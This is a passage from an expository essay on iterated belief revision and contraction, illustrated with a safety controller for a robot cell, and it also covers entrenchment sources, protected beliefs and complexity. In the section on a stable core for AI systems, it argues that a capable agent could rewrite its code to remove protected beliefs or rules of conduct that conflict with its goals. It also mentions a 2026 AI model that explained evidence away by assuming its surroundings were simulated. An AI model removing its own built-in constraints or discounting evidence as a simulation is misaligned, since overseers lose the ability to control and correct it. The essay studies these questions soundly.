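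Chandler and Booth (2019) show in *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* that natural, restrained and lexicographic revision are the only policies that meet three requirements. The policy must satisfy the four Darwiche-Pearl conditions and ignore how the situations are labelled. It must also reorder any two situations using only their previous order and whether the new information is true in each, except when one of them has to move to the front. A designer who wants a different policy must therefore drop a requirement or store more than an ordering. Aravanis and colleagues found that the Darwiche-Pearl conditions allow policies that no agent could follow if it stored only an ordering of situations.

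### What each policy costs

The guard's report is lost because of a general rule. If an agent uses natural revision and learns something that contradicts its current beliefs, its new beliefs are the same as if the report just before had never arrived. The agent can lose earlier reports too. According to Friedman and Halpern, when a surprise follows a series of unsurprising reports, the agent discards every report since the last point at which the surprise would have been consistent with its beliefs. If a controller has trusted its sensor since the morning and has learned twenty unsurprising things since, it can lose all twenty when it learns that the sensor has failed. It keeps only those it would have believed anyway on learning of the failure.

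Darwiche and Pearl objected to natural revision with the example of an observer who sees an animal that looks like a bird and, on closer inspection, is red. An expert then says it is a mammal, and under natural revision the observer stops believing that it is red. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, exclude natural revision for this reason and propose restrained revision instead. Among the policies that never completely ignore the report before last, restrained revision changes the ordering least and lexicographic revision changes it most.

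Restrained revision protects recent evidence less than the door example suggests. It moves some situations to the front, but among the rest it only breaks ties. Suppose the door has a strong spring, so that even with a broken sensor an open door is less plausible than a shut one. The controller then ranks "broken, open" at 3 instead of 2. After the same two reports, natural and restrained revision both leave it believing that the door is shut, even though the guard said it was open and nobody has contradicted him. With lexicographic revision, the controller still believes that the door is open.

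But lexicographic revision lets a single report outrank everything the agent believed before. For example, suppose the controller starts from the original ranks, receives the guard's report, and then learns that a working sensor could not have missed an open door. So either the sensor is broken or the door is shut. With natural or restrained revision, the controller concludes that the sensor works and the guard was wrong, whereas with lexicographic revision it concludes that the guard was right and the sensor is broken.

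The lexicographic controller is more cautious here only because the message was alarming. If "open" and "shut" are swapped throughout the example, the controller starts out believing that the door is open, and one message says that it is shut. The controller then learns that a working sensor would not be reporting an open door if the door were shut. Lexicographic revision leads it to conclude that the sensor is not working and to believe the message, so the arm may run at full speed because of one false message. Restrained revision leads it to trust the sensor and reject the message.

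Results about long-term learning favour lexicographic revision when reports are true. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) summarises work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets on which policies eventually lead an agent to the truth. Under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can reach the truth whenever any method can, but natural revision cannot always do so. Kelly called this failure of minimal-change policies "inductive amnesia". Later work by Baccini and colleagues identifies classes of problems in which natural revision does succeed. The advantage of lexicographic revision is therefore clearest for an agent with reliable instruments, and is a poor reason to choose it for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

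How an agent stores reports can matter as much as its revision policy. In the earlier case, the guard reported in one sentence that the door was open and the sensor broken, and the controller discarded the whole report when the camera showed that the door was shut. If the controller stores the two claims separately and uses lexicographic revision, it still believes that the sensor is broken. Under restrained revision with the original ranks, it would trust the sensor again even if it stored the claims separately.

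All three policies also accept each new report immediately. Friedman and Halpern doubt that an agent should treat observations this way. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster, drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. She will probably want to repeat the experiment before giving up her theory. Ranking functions let an agent accept reports with different degrees of firmness, but Friedman and Halpern find no well-motivated general way to choose the degree. Darwiche and Pearl's own operator gives a newly accepted claim firmness 1, the smallest possible, and Friedman and Halpern ask why that should be the right choice. In the door example, it leaves the controller undecided between the guard and the sensor when it learns that they conflict.

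One proposal is to treat only what the agent has directly observed as certain. The controller would store "the guard said that the door is open" as a fact, and "the door is open" as a conclusion that might be wrong. If two people give conflicting reports, the stored facts don't contradict each other, since both people did say what they said. The order in which facts arrive also stops mattering, because learning one and then another has the same effect as learning both at once. The drawback is that the designer must judge how plausible each report would be in each situation, such as how likely a guard is to call a shut door open.

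### Conservative and moderate contraction

AGM contraction by p adds the nearest situations in which p is false to the front of the ordering. Conservative contraction makes no other change. Moderate contraction also moves every other situation in which p is false ahead of the remaining ones in which p is true. Aravanis describes moderate contraction as the counterpart of lexicographic revision.

In the example of the door with the strong spring, the four situations have ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. This time the guard says only that the door might be open, so the controller contracts by "the door is shut". Under both policies, "works, shut" and "works, open" are then tied for first. Conservative contraction ranks "broken, shut" next and "broken, open" last, and moderate contraction reverses those two. When the technician then reports that the sensor is broken, the conservative controller again believes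 that the door is shut, while the moderate controller believes that it is open, even though the guard said only that it might be.

Neither result seems right, because the controller had reason to doubt that the door was shut and has learned nothing more about the door. A ranking function works better here. It brings both situations with an open door one step closer, so the two situations with a broken sensor rank equally and the controller has no opinion on whether the door is open.

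Moderate contraction is cautious in this example, but if "open" and "shut" were swapped, it would turn a doubt about whether the door is open into a belief that it is shut. A designer could choose the more cautious policy for each premise, but the ordering would then reflect what the designer fears as well as what is plausible, and the controller's diagnoses would become less reliable.

### When several premises fail at once

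One discovery can undermine several premises. Suppose a laboratory withdraws the test certificates for both the sensor and its cable. The controller should give up W, that the sensor works, and P, that the cable is intact, without concluding that either has failed. Say that its ordering is:

- 0: the sensor works and the cable is intact.
- 1: the sensor has failed and the cable is intact.
- 2: the sensor has failed and the cable is cut.
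- 3: the sensor works and the cable is cut.

If the controller contracts by W first, it adds the situation at rank 1. It still believes P, so contracting by P adds the situation at rank 2, and three situations are possible. If it contracts by P first, it adds the situation at rank 2, in which the sensor has failed as well, so it loses W too. Contracting by W then changes nothing, and only two situations are possible.

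The difference matters when a technician finds the cable intact. The controller that began with W still has no belief about whether the sensor works. The one that began with P has kept the belief "if the cable is intact, the sensor works", so it again believes that the sensor works, even though nobody has restored the sensor's certificate. Chandler and Booth see no principled way to prefer one order to the other.

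Contracting by a single combined sentence does not work in general either. A controller that gives up "W or P" gives up both W and P, but it also stops believing that at least one of them is true. This can remove too much, because a controller that loses confidence in both a presence sensor and a light curtain may still have good reason to think that at least one of them works.

Chandler and Booth start instead from the original beliefs. The controller works out what it would believe after giving up W alone and after giving up P alone, and keeps only the beliefs that appear in both results. Spohn had endorsed the same approach. In the example, this approach allows the situations at ranks 0, 1 and 2, and the controller loses the belief "if the cable is intact, the sensor works" because giving up W alone removes it.

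André Fuhrmann and Sven Ove Hansson rejected this approach because it implies that an agent that gives up more premises can never keep a belief it would have lost by giving up fewer. Chandler and Booth agree with Spohn that this objection is insufficient without an independent argument for weaker principles. They also reject a principle that Fuhrmann and Hansson tentatively proposed, which says that if giving up P already removes W, then whatever survives giving up P must also survive giving up both P and W. In the robot cell, this principle would restore trust in the sensor as soon as somebody found the cable intact, which is a good reason to reject it.

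The agent still needs a new ordering for the next refutation. Chandler and Booth build one with a method called TeamQueue aggregation. The agent contracts the original ordering by each premise separately and treats each resulting ordering as a queue, with the most plausible situations at the front. In the synchronous version, it merges the front groups of all the queues into the first level of the new ordering. It then deletes those situations from every queue and repeats the step to form the next level, until no situations are left.

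With conservative contraction, the queue for W begins with the situations at ranks 0 and 1, followed by 2 and then 3. The queue for P begins with 0 and 2, followed by 1 and then 3. Merging the fronts of the two queues puts the situations at ranks 0, 1 and 2 on the first level. The only remaining situation, a working sensor with a cut cable at rank 3, forms the second level.

Chandler and Booth show that keeping only the conditional beliefs that the separate orderings share, such as "if I learned that the cable was cut, I would believe that the sensor had failed", sometimes leaves a set of beliefs that fits no ordering. Their synchronous method keeps all the shared conditional beliefs and adds as few distinctions of plausibility as it can. It also counts identical orderings only once, so two premises that lead to the same ordering have no more influence than one. The method takes the contraction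 policy as given, so it inherits the faults of whichever policy the designer chose. It would also need adapting for agents that use ranking functions.

### Neural-network training as a series of revisions

Aravanis applies lexicographic revision and moderate contraction to the training of neural networks. These networks take inputs of 0 or 1 and have a single output, which a threshold converts to 0 or 1. Each possible input pattern represents a situation. The network's "belief set" at a given stage of training is everything that is true in all the patterns for which it outputs 1, and each adjustment of its weights may change that set.

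Aravanis proves that one lexicographic revision followed by one moderate contraction can reproduce each change, using the same two operations throughout training. The proof requires, in effect, that the network's answer to any input changes at most once. Training does not guarantee this, but Aravanis says it often holds in practical networks. In one example, a network learned to answer 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over four stages, and no answer changed back. In the other, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It classified 29 of its 30 training images correctly and also met the condition.

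The theorem is weak evidence that networks revise beliefs in the way the theory describes. Its proof derives the sentences for each step by comparing the network before and after the update, so it can describe a change only after it has happened. Aravanis had already shown that full meet revision and contraction, which discard far more than any sensible agent would, can reproduce the same updates. The proof also imposes a plausibility ordering from outside instead of identifying one inside the network. Neither example tests whether a network gives up the right premise when evidence refutes it, and language models differ from these networks in having a vastly larger input space and producing text instead of a single binary answer.

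## Who sets the ordering, and whether any belief should be protected

An ordering policy turns one ordering into the next, so somebody has to supply the first. The controller in the robot cell gives up W, the belief that its sensor works, because W has strength 2, while R, the belief that the sensor reported an empty cell, has strength 3. Those numbers were only an illustration, and the designer of a real controller would need a reason for the strengths they assign.

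### Sources of an ordering

Gärdenfors argued that an agent should keep the beliefs that explain the most. Doyle lists other reasons people give for keeping one belief over another. The preferred belief may be more specific, more recent, longer held or more probable, or it may come from a source with more authority. Recency and long standing conflict as criteria, but each suits a different kind of belief. The latest report of a guard's position is usually the best, while a rule that has held for ten years has passed more tests than one a contractor added last week.

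The reliability of a source is probably the easiest of these to measure. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, describe a way to give each report a weight of its own. The weight depends on how much likelier the report is when a claim p is true than when p is false:

λ(p) = P(report | p) / P(report | ¬p)

Suppose a camera's software reports a person in 99 per cent of occupied cells and in 0.1 per cent of empty ones. The likelihood ratio λ is then 990. If the designer treats each rank as a factor of ten, the report should shift the controller's belief by about three ranks. A controller that believed with firmness 2 that the cell is empty (E) would now believe with firmness 1 that it is occupied. A visitor's remark that somebody is inside might shift the belief by only one rank. Starting from firmness 2, one remark would reduce the controller's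 belief in E to firmness 1, and a second would leave it with no opinion.

With Spohn's formula, the designer sets how firmly the agent believes p after the report, and the order of two reports can affect the result, whereas order makes no difference with shifts. But shifts add up correctly only if the reports are independent, so reports from two visitors who heard the same rumour should not be counted separately.

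### Specific rules and general ones

Goldszmidt and Pearl's main proposal, System Z+, computes an ordering from the rules an agent holds. Each rule has the form "if a, then normally b" and a strength. The system gives every situation the lowest rank that the rules allow, which has the effect of putting specific rules above general ones. Take two rules:

- If the sensor reports an empty cell, the cell is empty (strength 3).
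- If the sensor reports an empty cell and the badge reader shows that somebody is inside, the cell is not empty (strength 1).

The system first finds the rules that can apply and hold true without breaking any other rule. The sensor rule qualifies because on most days nobody has badged in and the report is right, so its priority equals its own strength, 3. The badge rule doesn't qualify, because whenever it applies and holds true, the sensor rule is broken. A situation that breaks only the sensor rule has rank 4, one more than that rule's priority. The badge rule's priority is that rank plus its own strength of 1, or 5, and a situation that breaks it has rank 6.

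When the sensor reports an empty cell and the badge reader shows somebody inside, an occupied cell has rank 4 and an empty one has rank 6. The controller therefore believes that the cell is occupied, although the designer gave the badge rule the lower strength.

Goldszmidt and Pearl contrast this with Bernhard Nebel's method for revising belief bases, which needs a priority order but does not specify how to determine it. They add that the order should change whenever somebody adds a rule, which makes it impractical to write by hand. Their system recomputes the order automatically, but a person still has to write the rules and their strengths.

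A specific rule can also be wrong. Its specificity is good evidence that its author meant it as an exception, but no evidence that the exception is correct. Suppose somebody notices that staff forget to badge out in the evening and adds a third rule, with strength 0, that the cell is empty if the sensor reports it empty, the badge reader shows somebody inside and it is night. The new rule's priority is 6, above both of the others, so the controller believes at night that the cell is empty, and the arm may hit someone on the night shift.

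### When the sources disagree

A designer who uses several sources has to combine them, and they may rank the same beliefs differently. In the robot cell, the candidates are W, R and the rule that leads from them to E. Sensors fail more often than controllers misread reports, so W ranks lowest on reliability. R is a few seconds old, while W dates from the day of installation. The rule is the most general of the three.

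| Criterion | Give up first | Give up second | Give up last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | W | R | the rule |
| Long standing | R | the rule | W |
| Specificity | the rule | W | R |

If the agent ranks each pair of beliefs by a majority of the criteria, it would give up W before R, R before the rule, and the rule before W. The supplementary AGM postulates exclude such circular preferences.

Other voting methods don't solve the problem. Doyle applies an extended version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections to belief revision. It shows that when there are more than two options, no method of combining criteria can meet all the conditions it should. The method should accept any set of criteria and return a consistent ordering. It should follow the criteria when none of them disagree, and it should rank any two options that at least one criterion ranks. Its ranking of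 two options should not depend on which other options are available, and no single criterion should always decide the ranking.

The designer therefore has to relax one of them. If the ranking of W and R may depend on other options, the controller could give up W when W and R are the only candidates, but give up R when the rule is also a candidate. Doyle also considers putting the criteria in a fixed order, so that the second applies only when the first ranks neither option higher. He expects this to be inflexible and to need regular correction by hand.

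Designers have good reason to judge safety-relevant premises only by their probability of error and to treat the other criteria as evidence about that probability. A belief's long standing matters because the belief has survived many chances to fail, and a manufacturer's authority matters because manufacturers usually know their sensors. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't show how large the differences are. A designer with failure rates knows the size of those differences and can combine that information.

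Even a sensible ranking of individual beliefs can lead to poor choices among groups of them. Doyle imagines an agent with 1,001 beliefs of almost equal value that must give up either the most valuable one or all the others. An agent following a strict priority order keeps the most valuable belief and discards the other thousand. If the beliefs are about equally likely to be wrong, a single error is a far better explanation of the conflict than a thousand errors.

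### Revision as a choice

Doyle goes further and treats revision as a rational choice. To give up p, the agent considers every subset of its beliefs that does not imply p, including small ones, and adopts the one it prefers. It can prefer a set for any reason, such as saving computation or following a moral principle. Doyle proves that such an agent always satisfies closure, inclusion and success, but can violate the other five contraction postulates.

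One of these is vacuity, the postulate about giving up claims that the agent never believed. Suppose the controller believes that the arm's brake is worn, and this belief slows production. Somebody then tells the controller to stop assuming that the gate is locked, which it never assumed. An AGM controller keeps all its beliefs. A controller that follows Doyle's account and prefers not to believe that the brake is worn can drop that belief, although nobody has inspected the brake. If the agent always prefers to believe more, all eight postulates hold again, but the agent has the faults of maxichoice contraction, such as drawing gratuitous conclusions about the weather.

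Doyle allows these preferences because holding a belief can have drawbacks. Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's *1984*, is better off not knowing certain facts, because the authorities will torture him if he reveals that he knows them. Computation also takes time, so a practical agent might remove only the contradictions it can find quickly. In both cases the drawback comes from having a belief or working it out, whether or not the belief is true. In the robot cell, the danger comes from acting on a false belief, and a controller that drops unwelcome beliefs increases that danger.

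### Pollock's objection

Pollock and Gillies complained that an ordering could reflect personal preferences, and Doyle's account allows that. They proposed comparing arguments instead. In their theory, each perception and each pattern of inference has a strength, and an argument is as strong as its weakest part. Something that looks clearly red, for example, supports a belief better than something seen in dim light. If the sensor's argument for E has strength 0.90 and the camera's argument against E has strength 0.95, the controller believes the cell is occupied. If a blurred image lowers the strength of the camera's argument to 0.60, the controller keeps E. If the two arguments are equally strong, it believes neither conclusion.

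Pollock and Gillies also describe a case that a belief set cannot represent. Smith and Jones are equally trustworthy and accuse each other of lying, so a listener should believe neither accusation. If Smith then says that it is raining, the listener shouldn't believe him, because Jones's unresolved accusation is enough to undermine his word. The same applies if the sensor's self-test indicates that the camera is faulty and the camera's software indicates that the sensor is faulty. The controller believes neither, but it still should not rely on the sensor's next report of an empty cell. A belief set contains only what the agent accepts, so it includes neither accusation.

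Somebody must still decide how strong each perception and inference is, so personal judgement remains. But the designer now rates kinds of evidence, such as camera images in poor light, and can check each rating against past cases.

### Whether the cost of error belongs in the ordering

A false belief that the cell is empty can kill somebody, while a false belief that it is occupied loses a few minutes of production. This difference might seem a good reason to make the controller quicker to give up E. Some philosophers defend a related view about people, called pragmatic encroachment, on which a person needs better evidence to be justified in believing something when more depends on it. A controller that stores outright beliefs, without numerical degrees of confidence, may also seem to have no other way to account for the difference in harm.

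But the decision rule can take account of it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody is in the cell, a collision has a loss of 1,000, and stopping the arm has a loss of 1. The expected losses are:

- Keep moving: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10
- Stop: 1

The controller should stop, even though it believes the cell is empty and is 99 per cent likely to be right. It should keep moving only if the chance of a person being there is below 0.1 per cent. The stakes can also justify gathering more evidence. Suppose a perfect check adds a loss of 0.2. If the controller runs the check and stops only when it finds somebody, its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.21, which is lower than the expected loss from either moving or stopping without a check.

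Suppose the designer instead lowers the threshold for belief because a collision would be terrible, so that the controller believes the cell is occupied whenever the chance exceeds 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent the arm stops, as it should. But the controller also believes R and the rule, which together with an occupied cell imply that the sensor is broken. It will therefore order a new sensor, even though the cell is empty in 99 out of 100 such cases.

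The controller may also use the same belief for a decision where the opposite mistake is the dangerous one. Suppose a worker is missing during a fire, with a 1 per cent chance that she is in the cell and a 30 per cent chance that she is in the storeroom. The rescue crew should search the storeroom first, but a controller that believes she is in the cell would send the crew to the cell instead. The controller needs an accurate probability because no single distortion of the belief is cautious for both decisions.

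A controller without probabilities can still be cautious in its decision rule by requiring a firmer belief when more is at stake. Goldszmidt and Pearl justify rough ranks partly by arguing that most everyday decisions involve low payoffs, so orders of magnitude are precise enough. The stakes are higher when moving a heavy arm near people. If each rank is a factor of ten, firmness 2 corresponds to a chance of about 1 per cent that the belief is false, and firmness 3 to about 0.1 per cent, which is the break-even point. The designer should therefore require a firmness above 3, and preferably use real probabilities for this decision.

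### Beliefs beyond refutation

The most extreme ordering makes a belief impossible to refute. Standard AGM theory allows this only for logical truths, and it requires the agent to accept every report. Yet an agent should sometimes reject a report. Pollock and Gillies mention someone who seems to see pink elephants but knows that he is hallucinating, so he has evidence that his perception is unreliable. Logicians have also developed methods for rejecting a report because of its content, however reliable its source.

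David Makinson's *Screened Revision* (1997) gives the agent a core of protected beliefs. The agent accepts a report p only if p is consistent with the core beliefs it holds:

K # p = K ∗ p if p is consistent with K ∩ Core, and K otherwise

The revision ∗ must itself keep every belief in K ∩ Core. Sven Ove Hansson, Fermé, John Cantwell and Marcelo Falappa developed a more general method, credibility-limited revision. The designer specifies a set of credible claims, and the agent ignores any report outside it:

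K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p ∈ Credible, and K otherwise

Shielded contraction, by Fermé and Hansson, applies the same idea to giving up beliefs. The agent gives up p only if p belongs to a set of retractable claims:

K ⊖ p = K ÷ p if p ∈ Retractable, and K otherwise

The Levi identity connects these methods. To accept p, an agent must first give up ¬p. If it cannot give up ¬p, adding p would produce a contradiction, so it has to reject p.

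Suppose a designer protects W because so much depends on the sensor. If the manufacturer then withdraws the sensor's certificate, a controller that uses shielded contraction still believes W. The table shows how a controller that uses screened revision responds to three other messages. In the last column, R and the rule are also protected, which a designer might choose because the controller recorded R itself and the rule comes from the manual.

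| Message | Only W protected | W, R and the rule protected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: somebody is in the cell | Accepted; the controller gives up R and the arm slows | Rejected; the arm stays at full speed |
| Camera: somebody is in the cell and the sensor is broken | Rejected; the arm stays at full speed | Rejected; the arm stays at full speed |
| Technician: the cable is cut, so the sensor does not work | Rejected; the arm stays at full speed | Rejected; the arm stays at full speed |

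When the controller protects only W and learns that somebody is in the cell, it slows the arm but wrongly concludes that it misread the report. As a result, nobody repairs the sensor, and the arm returns to full speed at the next report of an empty cell. An agent can also explain evidence away like this when none of its beliefs are formally protected, as an AI model did in 2026 while assuming that its surroundings were simulated.

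The camera's second message is more informative than its first, but the controller responds worse to it. The message contradicts W, so screened revision discards all of it, including the part about the person. Fermé and Hansson's selective revision can avoid this by letting an agent accept part of a report. The controller could then accept that someone is in the cell and reject only the claim about the sensor.

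Protecting a set of beliefs also protects whatever they jointly imply. W, R and the rule together imply E, so a controller that cannot give up any of the three cannot give up E either. A designer could therefore protect three beliefs that each look harmless and prevent the controller from ever learning that somebody is in the cell.

A very firm belief is much safer than a protected one. If W has firmness 20 and each independent test the sensor fails lowers that by 5, the controller has no opinion on whether the sensor works after four failed tests and believes it is broken after five. If W is protected, the controller keeps believing it no matter how many tests the sensor fails.

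### Protecting a rule instead of a fact

A designer who wants reliable caution can protect a rule of conduct, such as "stop when a person may be present". No observation can refute this rule, so the controller can protect it without rejecting any report. When the camera shows somebody, the controller gives up E and the rule applies. The rule also applies when the image is blurred and the controller believes neither E nor its negation, because a person may be present. The designer has to define "may be present", for example as a chance above 0.1 per cent, and should account for the harm a collision would do in that definition.

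The rule of conduct works only if the controller can revise the beliefs that trigger it. If the designer also protects W, R and the rule that leads to E, the controller will never conclude that a person may be present, and it would hit the worker without breaking its rule of conduct.

People should still be able to change a protected rule, since firefighters, for example, might need to move the arm to free somebody trapped under it. But the change should require an instruction from someone authorized to give it, and a sensor reading should never be enough.

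### A stable core for an AI system

The strongest motive for protecting some of an AI system's beliefs is that a stable core might keep its behaviour predictable while everything else changes. *Wittgenstein and ML parameters vs architecture*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that people can doubt some things only because they hold others fixed, like the hinges on which a door turns. Its examples of hinge beliefs include "the external world exists" and "my memory is at least somewhat reliable over short timespans".

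The essay compares two neural networks that judge from photographs whether two children are siblings. One can learn from its training data that the order of the photographs doesn't matter. The other has this symmetry built into its architecture, so no training data can remove it, and it has about half as many parameters. The essay suggests, as a rough rule of thumb, that replacing learned beliefs with built-in ones would make AI safer but less capable. It doesn't argue for this or test it.

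Wittgenstein's idea gives limited support to protecting a belief like W. To test the sensor with a box, the controller must trust something else, such as its record of the sensor's reports. But it can test that record at another time while trusting the sensor. Every test requires some fixed beliefs, but no belief about equipment has to stay fixed in every test. The symmetry of siblinghood is a better candidate for permanent protection because it follows from the meaning of "sibling", so no photograph could refute it.

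A capable agent might also find ways around a built-in belief. Its adjustable parts could learn to compensate, much as physicists learned to use relativity while keeping their everyday intuitions about space and time. If it could rewrite its own code, it would have a reason to delete a belief that kept spoiling its predictions. It could also change its ordering to rank the belief lower, and Doyle extends his theory to agents that rationally revise their own preferences. No experiment has shown that an agent would remove a protected belief in this way, but the argument is plausible, especially for false beliefs. It applies less to rules of conduct, because a failed prediction is not evidence against a rule, but an agent whose goals conflict with a rule would still have a reason to remove it.

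Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, suggest using entrenchment, with no belief absolutely protected, to describe how strongly a language model holds the beliefs that underlie its values. In their example, a model would hold "vaccines are good for society" firmly and "technology is an inherent good" weakly. The amount of disagreement in the model's training text could help set these strengths. They hope that training a model to keep its beliefs consistent would require fewer examples of good behaviour. This is only a proposal, and they note that researchers have no way to detect contradiction or logical consequence in a network's internal representations.

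Their benchmark contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts that ask a model to defend opposite sides of a public controversy. Another model scores how well the two answers agree, from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and GPT-4o scored 25. A model that refuses both prompts counts as fully consistent. A high score therefore shows that a model takes a similar position under both framings, or declines to take one, but not how much evidence it would need to change its position. The proposed source of the ordering is also doubtful. Agreement in a body of text reflects how many people share a belief, so a model that took its entrenchment from that text could hold a popular error as firmly as a well-tested fact.

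## What an agent can compute

An agent with a good ordering still has to store it and work out what follows from it. Both tasks grow quickly with the number of beliefs. For beliefs about behaviour over time, no program can check in every case whether an ordering will let the agent give up a belief.

### Storing an ordering

The robot cell's sixteen situations are easy to store, but thirty basic claims give about a billion situations, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. There are even more sentences to order. If we count sentences that are true in exactly the same situations as one, four claims still yield 65,536 different sentences, and five yield more than four billion. Nebel (1996) points out in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* that the preferences the theory assumes are usually exponential or doubly exponential in the size of the belief base.

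An agent could store one formula for each level of the ordering if there were few levels. But Liberatore (2021), in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, notes that lexicographic and restrained revision can split levels until no two situations are tied. He proposes storing the history of reports, each with the policy the agent used to accept it, and working out the agent's beliefs from this list when asked. The agent can then change policy from one report to the next. For example, it could use lexicographic revision for a general rule from the manufacturer and natural revision for a remark about the present moment.

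Goldszmidt and Pearl store rules, which are far fewer than situations. They found that once uncertain reports arrive, the shifted ranking of situations may no longer have a compact description, so storing rules works less well.

An agent can also store too little information to give up a belief properly. *The Realizability of Revision and Contraction Operators in Epistemic Spaces* (2024) proves that some collections of belief states allow no AGM contraction. For example, a controller that records "the cell is empty" as a single yes or no cannot give up that belief without concluding that somebody is inside.

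### How hard revision is

Most of the work in revision consists of satisfiability tests, which check whether a set of sentences can all be true together. The controller tests its base together with ¬E, and if they cannot all be true, the base implies E. No known method solves every satisfiability problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nebel observes that every revision scheme contains satisfiability as a special case, so revision is at least as hard.

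Theorists classify harder problems by how many tests they need and how the tests depend on one another. The problem here is to decide whether the agent believes q after its revisions.

- coNP: one test is enough, and the agent believes q if the test finds no situation that makes q false.
- Δ₂ᵖ[log n]: the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.
- Δ₂ᵖ: the number of tests is polynomial, and each test can depend on the earlier answers.
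- Π₂ᵖ: something must hold for every candidate in a possibly huge collection, and checking one candidate already requires satisfiability tests.
- PSPACE: the program needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but may take exponentially long.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Liberatore classifies sequences of changes by an agent that starts with no information:

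| Changes in the sequence | Class |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic revision | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Natural revision | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Restrained revision | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Severe and moderate severe revision, which build on severe withdrawal | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Full meet, plain severe and very radical revision | Δ₂ᵖ[log n]-complete |
| Severe withdrawal | coNP-complete |

The problem in the last row is easy only because an agent that starts with no information has nothing to withdraw. If an agent mixes the operators, the problem stays within Δ₂ᵖ.

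A single revision can be harder to compute than a long sequence if the agent has no stored ordering. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) credits Eiter and Gottlob's *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (1992) with proving that approaches to classical propositional revision are Π₂ᵖ-complete. Suppose a power failure shows that in each of twenty cells either the sensor or the reading of its report is wrong. If the agent keeps only what all the largest consistent subsets of its base imply, it has about a million subsets to consider. With an ordering, it can search for the right level and ignore most of them.

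When planning, an agent also asks what it would believe if it learned one thing and then another. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, show that such questions are still Π₂ᵖ-complete, but become PSPACE-complete if negations may appear between the steps.

All these results concern particular methods. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (Sauerwald and Beierle, 2022) proves that iterated revision in general is Turing complete, even under the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, so some revision policy can carry out any computation a computer can. An inspector therefore cannot have a program that takes any policy and predicts whether the agent will ever reach a given state, because that program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

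### Maxi-adjustment, step by step

In the 1990s Mary-Anne Williams developed a method that needs only one number per belief. It starts from a finite partial entrenchment ranking, which assigns a rank to each sentence in a finite base and meets three conditions:

- The beliefs ranked above p do not together imply p.
- Contradictions have rank 0.
- Only logical truths have the top rank.

The agent computes the rank of any other sentence only when it needs it, using the weakest premise in the best derivation, as before.

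To give up p, an agent that uses Williams's maxi-adjustment takes these steps:

1. It computes the rank of p.
2. It keeps every belief ranked above p.
3. It goes through the remaining levels from the top down. At each level, it drops any belief that p implies. It also looks for minimal groups of beliefs on that level that would imply p together with what it has kept from higher levels, and drops their members.
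4. It keeps all other beliefs at their old ranks.

This example uses a base of five beliefs from the robot cell. Four keep their earlier strengths, and the fifth, G, is the new belief that the gate is locked. E again has rank 2. In the table, "plain adjustment" means the entrenchment rule using only these ranks.

| Belief | Rank | After giving up E by plain adjustment | After giving up E by maxi-adjustment |
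|---|---|---|---|
| If W and R, then E | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| R: the sensor reported an empty cell | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| W: the sensor works | 2 | dropped | dropped |
| G: the gate is locked | 2 | dropped | 2 |
| S: the date of the last service | 1 | dropped | 1 |

With maxi-adjustment, the controller keeps the rule and R because they rank above E. At level 2 it drops W because W completes an argument for E. It keeps G at level 2 and S at level 1 because neither completes such an argument. If W and R had both ranked 2, they would have formed one minimal group and the controller would have dropped both.

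In *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza use maxi-adjustment in a program that selects web pages for a user. The program uses pages the user has judged relevant or irrelevant to learn which keywords the user wants. In their example, "business" appears in all five relevant pages and no irrelevant ones, so the belief that the user wants business pages gets rank 0.856. "Art" appears in all five irrelevant pages, so the belief that the user does not want art also gets 0.856. An engineer adds the rule that a page about sculpture is about art. The program then infers that the user does not want sculpture, and raises the rank of that belief from 0.785 to 0.856.

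Later the user starts to approve pages about sculpture. The program gives up "not sculpture" and must also give up "not art", because "not art" and the rule together imply "not sculpture". It keeps "business", although all three beliefs had the same rank. Lau and colleagues contrast this with severe withdrawal. If "business" ranks highest among four wanted keywords and the user loses interest in it, severe withdrawal removes all four, although someone tired of business may still like art.

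Lau and colleagues did no quantitative evaluation, so the example shows how the method works but is not evidence that the program selects better pages. They also give the sculpture rule the top rank, which Williams's definition reserves for logical truths. The program could therefore never give up the rule, whatever feedback it received about sculpture or art.

Maxi-adjustment treats two beliefs as independent unless the base connects them. This preserves the belief about the service date, but if the gate's lock reports through the same faulty cable as the sensor and nobody has entered this fact, the controller would mistakenly keep G after losing W. The controller may also be too sure of its diagnosis. If the camera shows a person and the controller accepts ¬E with rank 5, then ¬E, the rule and R imply with rank 3 that the sensor is broken. Under Spohn's formula, the same diagnosis had firmness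 1 because the evidence against E also weakened R.

### Beliefs about what will happen over time

Engineers often state requirements for machines in linear temporal logic, or LTL. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including X ("at the next step"), F ("at some point") and G ("always"). The requirement that the arm never moves while a person is present is

G ¬(moving ∧ person)

A controller that follows this norm may also believe that the arm will in fact behave this way (belief N). If an engineer finds a flaw in the arm's software, the controller should give up N.

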